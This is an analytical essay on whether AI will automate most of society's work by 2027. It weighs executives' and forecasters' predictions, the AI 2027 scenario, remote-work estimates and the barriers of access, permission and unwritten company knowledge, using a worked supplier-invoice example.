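# Will AI automate most of society's work by 2027, and how much does limited access to real workflows delay it?

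## What the 2027 claim says, and what stands between a model and a job

Since 2024, several heads of AI companies and some forecasters have predicted that AI will be able to do most white-collar or computer-based work by about 2027. People who repeat the prediction often stretch it into the claim that AI will automate most of society's work by then. A common reply is that much real work happens in company software, private records and conversations that a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) can't see or change, so even a very able model would leave most of that work undone. Both sides could be right, because often one is talking about what AI will be able to do and the other about what it will actually do.

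### The versions of the claim

"Automate" can mean two things. Technical automation means that an AI system could do a task as well as a paid human if it had the inputs and access. Deployed automation means that the system is doing the task in place of human labour. Years can pass between the two. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey Global Institute study, that electricity took more than 30 years to spread. In 2023, only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud, which had been widely available since the mid-2000s. Economists call this spread of technology through firms and households diffusion. Forecasters allow for diffusion in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, where the median respondent in each of five groups, including AI company employees, expected substantial advances in AI's abilities by 2030 but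 only small declines in labour force participation.

People seem to find it hard to separate feasibility from adoption when they answer a question about automation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The combined forecast for tasks was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For occupations, it was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the answers should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of nearly 70 years between the 50% dates, but they raise the possibility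 that respondents took the occupations question to be about adoption, despite its wording. The forecasts are now three years old, and the gap is more useful than the dates themselves.

A task is one piece of work, such as comparing an invoice with an order. A workflow is a chain of tasks leading to a result, and a job is the bundle of tasks and responsibilities that one person holds. Most published estimates of AI's effect on work begin with the US Department of Labor's occupational database, which splits about 1,000 occupations into nearly 19,000 tasks. Researchers judge the tasks one by one and then add them back up into jobs, a step where a lot can go wrong. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of massage therapists. According to an earlier, widely used method, language models can help with 44% of the occupation's tasks,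 including writing treatment plans and keeping records. The paper estimates that those tasks take up only 16% of a therapist's working hours. But in the occupations where models can help with the most tasks, the estimated share of working time is higher than the share of tasks.

"Can help with" is also a weaker standard than it sounds. The earlier method, from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, counts a task as exposed if a language model tool would cut the worker's time on it by at least half with no loss of quality. The worker is still doing the task, so the often-quoted result that 80% of the US workforce has at least a tenth of its tasks exposed is not an estimate of how much work could be or has been automated. The scores also depend on who does the scoring. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), which examines what the scores measure, cites a replication with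 three newer models as raters, in which average exposure diverged 3.6-fold.

Even if AI took over 90% of the tasks in a job, that share alone wouldn't tell us whether fewer people would do the job. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* considers a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that the remaining 10% could expand to fill the day, with the lawyer far more productive. Alternatively, clients may need fewer lawyers.

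Most of the original predictions concern knowledge work, meaning work whose inputs and outputs are mainly information and which people do mostly on a computer. Researchers define this category differently. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, uses the share of an occupation's tasks that are digital. The most exact version of the claim now in use is probably in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which describes a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. This definition covers what the system can do and at what cost, but not how widely it is used, so it could be met while most offices carried on as before.

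The date is ambiguous too. In early December 2026, "by the start of 2027" is a few weeks away, so a claim about deployed automation by then is effectively about the present and can be checked against data on employment and use. "By the end of 2027" leaves about a year. New models will certainly arrive in that time, but much of the dispute is about whether companies can reorganize their work around them as quickly.

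### How much of society's work happens on a computer

An AI system without a body can at most take over the work that doesn't need one. Dingel and Neiman (2020) give the best-known estimate of that share in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* They used worker surveys to rule out occupations that, for instance, require outdoor work every day or involve handling objects as a very important part of the job. They found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. They call the 37% an upper bound. It includes nearly all of the country's 8.8 million teachers, and without them it falls by about six percentage points.

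Counting tasks gives a similar total. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used a language model to label every task in the same database and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. But only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, because remote tasks are scattered through jobs that also require someone to be there.

If AI perfectly did every job that an American could do from home, 63% of US jobs would remain, or 54% if jobs are weighted by wages. The remaining share is much larger worldwide. Soares, Bonnet and Berg (2021), in *Working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated that 18% of the world's workers could work from home, with 27% in high-income countries and 13% in low-income ones. At the World Bank, Garrote Sanchez, Gomez Parra and colleagues accounted for internet access and estimated that one job in five could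 be done from home worldwide, but only one in 26 in low-income countries. By all of these estimates, automating all remote work would leave most of society's work unautomated.

The share of work done from home is smaller still, and it depends on whether one counts hours, days or employees. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average weekly hours of work and percent of hours teleworked* (2026), telework makes up 15.5% of all US hours worked in March 2026. WFH Research (2026), a survey project that counts full paid days, puts the share at about 26% in June. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2026), in *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers*, find that about 11% of full-time employees worked fully remotely in May. None of these is a good measure of computer work, since many people work at a screen in an office all day.

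European data come closer to that. According to Eurostat's *Employment statistics* (2023), nearly 30% of employed people in the EU used digital devices for all or most of their working time in 2022. The share was 46.6% in Luxembourg and under 20% in Romania, where more than half of workers used no digital device at work. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* reports a survey in which 90% of EU workers use digital tools, but that figure includes people who use them only briefly, such as a nurse who types in a temperature and goes back to the patient.

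Only the McKinsey estimate is above half. Yee and colleagues calculate that existing technology, including some shown only in a laboratory so far, could in theory automate 57% of US work hours. Software accounts for 44 points of this and robots for 13. They class 65% of all hours as non-physical and 35% as physical, so software could do roughly two-thirds of the non-physical hours (44 out of 65) and robots a little over a third of the physical ones (13 out of 35). For software alone to pass half of all hours, it would have to cover 77% of the non-physical ones.

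The non-physical share is nearly twice the remote share, and the main reason seems to be that Yee and colleagues sort work by the capabilities it requires rather than where it happens. For example, a classroom teacher who notices from a pupil's face that the lesson isn't getting through is doing non-physical work. About a third of the non-physical hours draw on social and emotional skills like this, which Yee and colleagues consider mostly beyond current AI.

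The 57% is also the more cautious of two scenarios; the other gives 65%. It covers only paid hours, so it leaves out unpaid care and housework, which are surely part of society's work. Yee and colleagues use "agents" for any technology that automates non-physical work, which is much broader than the usual meaning in AI. They present the 57% as technical potential and say adoption "may take decades". But the estimate dates from November 2025, and models have improved a good deal since, so a new count might well put software alone above half of US hours. That would make a strong version of the technical claim true for the United States, but it wouldn't strengthen the deployed version.

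Automating a minority of work can still have a very large effect on the economy. Epoch AI modelled what would happen to the US economy if AI multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and half of the people displaced moved to other work. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily one kind of work can replace another. At a pessimistic value of 0.5, output roughly doubles, because the work that still needs people on site limits the total. At a value of 10, output grows more than tenfold.

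### From a model to a finished piece of work

A language model on its own takes in text or images and returns text. To let it act, developers make it into an agent by running it in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. An agent can operate software through an API, which lets one program send commands directly to another, or through computer use, where the agent works from screenshots and uses mouse and keyboard commands, as a person would.

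The agent also has to find out the workflow's state, which is the condition, at a given moment, of the systems and people the workflow depends on. Examples include an unpaid invoice, an open support ticket or a promise somebody made by phone. The integration gap is the difference between a model that could do a task if handed it and one that does it inside the real workflow. The gap has three parts. Reach is having an interface the model can operate, permission is being allowed to access the workflow, and context is knowing the relevant state.

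An ordinary piece of office work has all of them. Say a small manufacturer orders 500 pump seals at €12 each, for a total of €6,000. The supplier then invoices €12.60 a seal, or €6,300. An accounts clerk has to find out which price is right and then pay.

The task requires only text. Once somebody pastes in the two documents, a current model can compare them, find the extra 60 cents, work out the €300 difference and draft a polite email to the supplier about it.

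Next the clerk checks in the warehouse system that 500 seals arrived, then opens the supplier's portal, a website with price lists and credit notes. A model needs reach for this step. The portal has no API, so an agent would have to click through it by computer use, and it can't continue if the site blocks automated visitors. If the agent does get in, it finds that the supplier raised the list price a week after the order, so the old price should stand and the supplier owes a credit of €300.

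That conclusion is reasonable but wrong. In March the purchasing manager phoned the supplier to complain about a late shipment and got 10% off the next order, but nobody wrote it down. The correct amount is €5,400, which the clerk knows because she sits across from him and heard the call. The model lacks that context, and no error message would flag the mistake. It would request the €300 credit, receive it, and pay €600 too much with the paperwork in order.

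Payment is the last step. The accounting program may well have an API for it, but the company lets only two named people approve payments above €5,000. The owners would have to give the model permission, perhaps after consulting their auditor and their bank. They might be more willing to do so if the model were more capable.

The phone call is the hardest part of the example to interpret, because it is unclear whether the model failed because it lacked access or because it lacked ability. A new clerk wouldn't have known about the discount either, but a good one would have asked the purchasing manager before paying, and after a few months would have learned which suppliers tend to make side agreements.

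Estimates and tests of AI at work usually close much of this gap in advance. BCG's *AI will reshape more jobs than it replaces* counts a task as automatable only if the data it needs are observable or available to the AI system, so the estimate assumes the access problem is already solved for that task. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) drew on 2,131 computer tasks from 287 occupations, and each test task came with its input files and with the software already set to the right starting point. That is a sensible way to measure technical automation, but it is a bit like handing the clerk a folder with the invoice, the order, the price list and a note about the phone call. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* likewise criticizes tests built from self-contained tasks for leaving out the tacit knowledge that real work relies on.

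There are four competing views of what stands between models and jobs. The most optimistic is that models are improving so fast that they will be able to do most knowledge work by about 2027, and that limited access will not hold them back for long. A second is that the work sits in software, records and situations that models cannot reach or change, so greater ability alone will leave most of it undone. A third is that access is the smaller problem, because models still lack abilities that jobs require, above all continual learning, which means getting better at a particular job by doing it and keeping what was learned. The fourth is that organisations, law and security concerns will keep models' access mostly restricted for years, however able they become.

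## The case that AI can do most work by about 2027

Among the most optimistic forecasters, some predict what AI will be able to do, and others predict that jobs will disappear. The predictions about ability have held up better so far. They are based on the trend in what models can do, the expectation that AI will speed up its own development, and the claim that a capable enough system won't need much help getting into a company's software.

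### What executives and researchers predicted

Miles Brundage, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for very capable AI before leaving to do independent policy research, made one of the clearest forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The forum post *Ex-OpenAI AGI Readiness Director predicts AI will handle most computer-based work* reproduces his prediction that AI will do most computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by 2027, with some fields getting there sooner and possibly all of them by the end of that year. He was judging only the results, not the value people place on having a particular person do something. He also explained that he meant AI would be able to do the work, not that it would be doing it everywhere, so this is a forecast of technical automation.

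Brundage has also bet Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, that AI will manage at least eight of ten set tasks by the end of 2027. If it does, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000. Somebody who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% confident to accept Brundage's side of the bet. Marcus and Brundage drew the tasks from Marcus's essays on what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as people in all areas, so this bet too is about ability.

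Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set a tighter deadline. He told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would have "fully automated" the tasks in white-collar work, such as those of accountants and lawyers, within 12 to 18 months. That deadline falls between February and August 2027, so it hasn't passed. His claim sounds like a prediction of deployed automation, although he also spoke of human-level performance on most professional tasks, which is a claim about ability. In June, he said on a podcast that he had meant AI would assist people in office jobs, not take over the jobs (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*). This is partly compatible with his earlier claim, because AI could automate many tasks without eliminating the jobs they belong to. But a task that a worker still completes with AI's help isn't fully automated, so to that extent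 he did retreat.

Dario Amodei has made both kinds of prediction. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. He thought this could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. This prediction is about technical automation. His definition covers part of the integration gap, because the model has all the interfaces that a person working remotely has, including mouse and keyboard, but it doesn't imply that employers have given the model access to their systems.

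Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI of this kind in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the chance of that at around 6%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the number is out of date. The post also criticises Anthropic for not defining its prediction more precisely and not making intermediate predictions that people could check. That criticism still seems fair, since the date is only weeks or months away and people can easily disagree about what would count.

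Amodei's warning about jobs is a prediction of deployed automation. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Mousicos overstates this by applying it to all white-collar jobs. The prediction hasn't failed, because its window runs until May 2030, but nothing on that scale had happened by May 2026, the earliest date he gave. That month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and that his intuitions had been "just off". Mousicos counts Amodei among the executives who also backed away that month. She doesn't quote him, but she may be referring to his suggestion that the last 10% of a job could expand to fill the day.

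In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. By September 2025 the 90% forecast had proved wrong for the software industry as a whole. In October he said that it was true of many teams at Anthropic, and as of late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. This difference between Anthropic and the wider industry is what one would expect if adoption lags behind ability, because Anthropic's engineers have early access to the models and don't need a purchasing department's approval. Even so, the forecast covered only the writing of code, and Amodei said at the time that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

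Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, made the boldest claim about employment. In 2017 he predicted that AI would replace half of all jobs, and he later gave the timeframe as ten years, which means 2027. When Fortune (2024) asked whether the forecast still held, he called it "uncannily accurate". Automation deployed on that scale would be obvious, and at the start of December 2026 the world is nowhere near it.

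Lee has since returned to a different forecast, from 2019, that AI could displace about 40% of jobs worldwide by 2034. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40% of jobs* that Lee said in December 2026 that 40% now looked "very conservative", but gave no date for the larger number. Ganglani also cites a McKinsey projection that the US economy will lose roughly 36 million jobs to displacement by 2035, well under half of all US jobs, and create about 41 million. Lee also complained that most chief executives treat AI as one more piece of software for the IT department to install. Because AI "can't take accountability", he wants a human to be in charge of every consequential task it does and to answer to managers and the board. Both remarks make it harder to see how half of all jobs could disappear quickly.

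### The AI 2027 scenario

The most detailed version of the case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material to make it more readable. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that can do the work of the best human coder, but faster and more cheaply. By August it has one that can do the same for all AI research, and by December it has superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

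The scenario forecasts much slower change in the wider economy. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for most of 2027. In July it releases a cheaper one that is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, while consultants who integrate AI into businesses do very well. By October, leaked evaluations show that OpenBrain's newest secret model could automate most white-collar jobs. Yet according to a footnote for that month, AI is doing 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment, up 1% in a year, is well within its historical range. AI begins to transform the economy only in 2028, after OpenBrain releases a superintelligent model to the public.

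Dingel and Neiman estimated that 37% of US jobs can be done from home, and a quarter of those would be about 9% of all jobs. So in the scenario that made the 2027 date famous, AI is able to do most white-collar work by autumn 2027 but is actually doing perhaps a tenth of all work. People who cite it as predicting that AI will automate most of society's work by 2027 have misread it.

In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, its authors explain that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. It can fall well after the most likely year if the event could also happen in many later years. Eli Lifland, a co-author and competitive forecaster, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder when the scenario came out. In AXRP's *50* (2026),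 a podcast interview, he says the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Alexander gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as in the story.

The authors have moved their dates in both directions since then. In July 2025 they pushed their median for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half. They now forecast a slightly different milestone, the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought these medians forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the two forecasters expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts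 slightly earlier again. It also makes explicit the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

An automated coder is still a long way from AI that can do most work. The forecasters set a separate milestone for AI that matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work, and they expect AI to reach it after coding is automated. Neither milestone includes time for employers to adopt the system.

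AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and the first half of 2026 are now old enough to check. Its authors estimate that events have moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they include. They consider the early 2026 chapter on the automation of coding very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate, since China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies aren't as secure as OpenBrain was supposed to be by then. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

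### From better software agents to most knowledge work

The case for such early dates relies heavily on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this by timing skilled people on software tasks and testing models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate, such as 80%. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

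The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. A horizon of one hour that doubles every seven months grows to about 35 hours in three years. If it doubles every four months, it grows to 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. AI 2027 assumes that the trend keeps accelerating, and projects that by March 2027 an AI could do software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability.

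We can extend this to most work only if software is a reasonable guide to the rest. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander argues that models are in a sense already clever enough, because they can answer questions in quantum physics, which take more intelligence than most knowledge work. In his view, they fall short because they get confused, take too little initiative, misread their situation and make things up. He thinks these weaknesses are shrinking about as fast as the time horizon is growing, but admits this is a subjective impression.

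Kokotajlo made a related argument in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an April 2025 interview that he and Alexander gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that critics keep finding a limitation of current models and concluding that the whole approach is doomed, and that new models overcome the limitation a year or two later. When a model can't do something, he suggested first asking whether anyone trained it to. Alexander added that forecasters had generally underestimated the pace of progress. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date had moved from about 2050 in 2020 to 2030 by the time of the interview.

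That record is a good reason not to dismiss early dates, but forecasters who underestimated the pace of progress before could overestimate it now. Patel objected that every stage of progress since 2021 had been harder than the most optimistic people expected, and that call-centre workers still had their jobs even though one would have expected AI to be good at that work.

The forecasters behind AI 2027 have become less satisfied with the time horizon as a measure. They don't know how long a horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they track uplift minus one. In the simplest version of the model, they assume this difference grows exponentially.

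Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder around the spring of 2028.

Estimates of the starting point vary widely. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4 on average. With the other two estimates unchanged, the wait is about 44 months starting from 1.04 and about 13 months starting from 4. So even if Anthropic's staff are right about themselves, by this calculation AI would automate coding in the second half of 2027 and the rest of knowledge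 work later.

To get from there to doing most knowledge work within months, AI has to speed up AI research. Alexander told Patel that this is why the scenario concentrates on coding. He and his co-authors are more interested in when AI will start to accelerate research than in when it will learn the last few things that only humans can do, because they expect faster research to produce those abilities too. The position is coherent but hard to test early, since they don't expect bookkeeping, for example, to get much attention until later, so a model that is bad at it in 2026 is hardly evidence against them.

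The scenario measures AI's effect on research with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027 and about 50 in September. The scenario assumes that adding researchers brings less than proportional gains. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding quickly stops being the main constraint. The company still needs computing power for experiments and good judgement about which ones to run. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, which grows at its normal speed, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress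 about five times as fast.

This case assumes that a shortage of computing power will slow automated research without stopping it. Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, since nobody knows whether progress would fizzle out or "go vertical" if there were far more research talent than computing power to support it. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the developments they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. At the slowest pace, those developments would take until the end of 2031.

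### Why integration might not hold things up

A model that could do an accountant's work would still need access to the accounting system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that getting access would become easier as models improved. Companies have to do a lot of tedious work to fit a chatbot into their business, but he expected AI to develop into a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company much as a new remote employee does. It would use the same programs as everyone else, message its colleagues and work on projects by itself. Companies already know how to take on remote staff, so they could skip most of the custom integration.

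Aschenbrenner argued that companies would leave much of the potential of weaker models unused because integrating them takes so much effort. The drop-in worker might then arrive before companies had finished that integration, and the economic effect would come as a sudden jump. If he is right, we can infer little about 2027 from slow adoption in 2026. The argument could still be correct even though it also gives people a convenient way to excuse predictions that are running late.

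The disputed invoice for the pump seals is a good test. The supplier's portal has no API, but a drop-in worker would log in and click through it as the clerk does, unless the site blocked it. With an account on the company's chat program, it could also ask the purchasing manager whether he had agreed a different price. That would solve the problem of reach and, if the AI messaged him without being told to, much of the problem of context. It wouldn't solve the problem of permission. Companies don't usually let a new hire approve payments above €5,000 either, and Aschenbrenner's comparison gives the owners no reason to trust an AI sooner than they would trust a person.

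The argument also depends on a model that can reliably operate unfamiliar programs from the screen and learn a company's habits on the job. In the AI 2027 scenario, a developer called OpenBrain trains for some of this directly. It builds a curriculum to teach a model to use Slack, a workplace messaging program, and pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. By January 2027 it updates its model every day, so the model never really finishes learning. But those updates come from data that the previous day's version generated at OpenBrain, so they might make the model a better accountant in general without teaching it anything about a particular manufacturer's suppliers.

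Alexander goes further than Aschenbrenner and argues that AI could do the integration itself. Computers were hard to adopt, he writes, because a company needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software, and might not have wanted to hire the staff. An AI that can do most knowledge work can do those jobs too. A company could sign a contract with an AI developer one day, and the AI could start connecting itself to the company's systems the next. It could also plan how to train the human staff to work with it.

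This argument is strong on reach, because connecting an old accounting program to a new one is software work, which is what models do best. The AI could also help with context by interviewing employees and writing down what they know. The argument is again weakest on permission, because the company has to open its systems before the AI can connect to anything, and in some industries the law has to allow it. Alexander calls regulation a very strong argument for a longer delay, but he answers that it has held up even Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, by only about five years. Some jobs won't need government approval, and he expects success in those to win over regulators elsewhere. That is plausible, but a five-year delay would put the change well past 2027.

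There is some evidence that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. Alexander estimates that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than PC companies' did at the same stage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. Revenue shows that customers find a product worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much labour the product replaces. Programmers can also adopt an AI agent unusually easily, because they work in text, already have access to the code and can usually undo a mistake.

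AI can't fully integrate itself into companies until it can do everyone's job in the IT department, and an AI that can do that is more or less the same AI that can do most knowledge work. Weaker models can do part of the integration earlier, but if AI that can do all of it arrives in the last months of 2027, companies will do most of their integrating in 2028 or later. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, and thinks it will probably take more than three years from then until AI is doing even half of them.

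## The case that models cannot reach the work

Alexander's AI can start connecting itself to a company's systems only after somebody gives it access, and even then much of the information it needs may not be in those systems. People who doubt the 2027 date because of integration start from these limits. A model can act only on the information it receives and through the tools somebody has given it, while a lot of office work consists of finding out how things stand and then changing them. They argue that a more capable model would still lack information it was never given, such as the contents of the purchasing manager's phone call.

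OpenAI (2026) made a similar argument when it launched Frontier, a platform for running agents inside companies. It wrote that what was slowing its customers down "isn't model intelligence" but how they build and run agents. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI was selling a remedy for that problem and had little reason to blame its own models. But it does show that someone can hold the integration view without being sceptical about AI.

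The information a model needs can be out of reach in a closed or old computer system, in somebody's head, or in the physical world. The invoice for the pump seals involves all three. The supplier's prices are behind a portal, the purchasing manager remembers the discount, and the number of seals depends on what is actually in the box, which the warehouse system lists as 500 only because somebody typed that in.

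### How a company's data becomes usable

Sarah Constantin's 2024 essay *The Great Data Integration Schlep* ("schlep" is Yiddish for a tedious haul) is the best-known account of the trouble with company systems. Constantin worked in 2016 and 2017 at Palantir, which sells data software to large organisations, and she writes mainly about manufacturers. She argues that before a manufacturer can apply AI or even basic statistics to its data, somebody has to obtain, digitise and clean the data, and set up computers to store and serve them. Many companies haven't done this.

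Getting the data mostly means persuading people. Constantin says it is not unusual for a vendor to find a multimillion-dollar sale easier than getting the data it needs to deliver what it sold. Some of the resistance is about security. Chip makers fear espionage and may keep whole facilities off the internet, and in a large company two departments' IT policies can contradict each other. One company required even potential vendors to spend over $1 million on a secure room for its data. Employees also worry that the new tool will replace them or make their results look bad, departments keep data from rival departments, and some people are just busy.

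Palantir dealt with this by sending at least a third of its staff, by Constantin's account, to customers' sites to install the software, teach employees to use it and negotiate for access. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) reports that until 2016 the company had more of these "forward deployed engineers" than ordinary software engineers. They looked for customers in serious trouble and won over the executives, who could order cooperation, and the front-line workers, who would ask for the tool. They then used both groups to get past middle managers who wanted to keep an outside vendor away. Constantin thinks this work is virtually impossible to automate.

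Even after the vendor gets access, many of the records aren't usable. Lab notebooks, quality reports and work orders may exist only on paper. Constantin heard of a major aerospace manufacturer that kept its quality test results as scans of handwritten forms, which nobody could search or check for trends. Other data never leave the machine that generated them, so the team running one machine may not see another machine's readings.

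Cleaning means putting the data into a consistent form, and it takes more judgement than one might expect. A table might have two identical columns of sensor readings. They could be copies, in which case one can be deleted, or they could come from two sensors that matched because somebody had switched off the setting that makes them differ. The analyst can't tell from the table and has to ask a person who knows the machine. A reader of the essay who works in clinical research gave another example. Doctors running trials sometimes insist on recording "Investigator Decision" as the reason for stopping a treatment, although the standard list has only "Physician Decision" and somebody will later have to convert every entry.

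The last step, setting up the computers, involves more than engineering. Constantin says companies often need a year or more to start using a large commercial system such as Salesforce, which keeps customer and sales records, and whole industries of consultants exist just to help them. Even then, the result can go to waste. At one of her customers, about ten data scientists produced a single risk score for another department, whose head didn't believe in probabilities and threw it away.

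Her evidence is her own experience, some of it from a single vendor, and a few second-hand accounts. She doesn't measure how long any step takes. Palantir's preference for customers in crisis also means the companies she saw from the inside were probably messier than average. However, one of her readers described a similar problem at a hedge fund, where staff spent a lot of time cleaning the financial data it bought, even though specialist vendors had already standardised it.

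A bigger reservation is that Constantin was writing about companies that want to train a model on a large dataset or learn from their private research data, which does require the data to be in one place. An agent, by contrast, can look things up in several systems one after another, as a clerk does. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, tested this on a fictional company with 250 customer accounts in a simulated Salesforce and 3,000 support tickets in a separate simulated help desk. One question was what percentage of accounts in each size class had an urgent ticket still open. When agents could write and run code, the four strongest models answered between 22 and 25 of 27 such questions correctly, though nobody had merged the systems for them. GPT-6 Astra answered 24 correctly with code and 8 without.

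So an agent with access can answer many questions without a tidy central dataset, which removes a good part of the engineering that Constantin describes. But the researchers gave the agents access to every system, so the test doesn't cover the case where a department won't share its data. They also generated nearly all the records from one consistent source, which left little to clean.

### Facts that no system holds

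Companies also run on arrangements that nobody has written down. One Useful Thing's *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025), by the management professor Ethan Mollick, describes a study by Ruthanne Huising of teams who had to map how their own company worked. They found processes whose output nobody used, duplicated work, and semi-official ways of getting things done. After a manager took him through the map, the chief executive admitted that he didn't control how the company operated and that his grasp on it was "imaginary".

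Mollick connects this to the garbage can model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers often meet more or less by chance. Traditional automation needs clear rules and defined processes, which such an organisation lacks. He thinks this is why many American workers (43% by the figure he gives) had used AI at work, but mostly informally, on their own problems. To go further, a company would have to find out what its staff really do and build tools around that, which is slow.

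Mollick then gives an argument against his own account. AI researchers have repeatedly found that, given enough computing power, systems that learn from results beat systems that experts build from human knowledge. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without chess theory. Perhaps a company could likewise define a good sales report, train an AI to produce one, and let it work out how to get through the company's messy processes. As evidence, he cites an OpenAI agent trained on outcomes that produced a working Excel file, while a carefully hand-designed rival produced one with errors. He leaves the question open, and one spreadsheet is too little evidence to settle it.

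Training on results requires someone who can recognise a good result. An auditor who saw only the paperwork for the pump seals would mark the €600 overpayment as a success, and an AI trained on such marks would learn to repeat the mistake.

Gruenbaum and colleagues built a test around facts like these. In one question, the contract record shows that a customer is owed a 0% service credit. But on a recorded call, a salesperson promised five percentage points for each month of the contract in which the customer opened an urgent support ticket, up to 15. The customer opened urgent tickets in four months, so the correct credit is the 15% maximum. To find that, an agent has to not rely on the contract record alone, find the promise among 3,506 recorded calls, and apply it to the tickets.

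The best of 12 agents got 18 of 24 attempts right, and four of the six models never got more than 6. Two questions required the agent to choose among similar records, such as three renewal offers of which the customer had signed one. The agents got only one of 84 attempts at these questions right. The test is small, with eight questions about one made-up company, but it complicates the integration argument, because the agents had access to everything they needed and most still failed. However, the agents could look for the promise only because the company records its calls, and nobody recorded the purchasing manager's calls.

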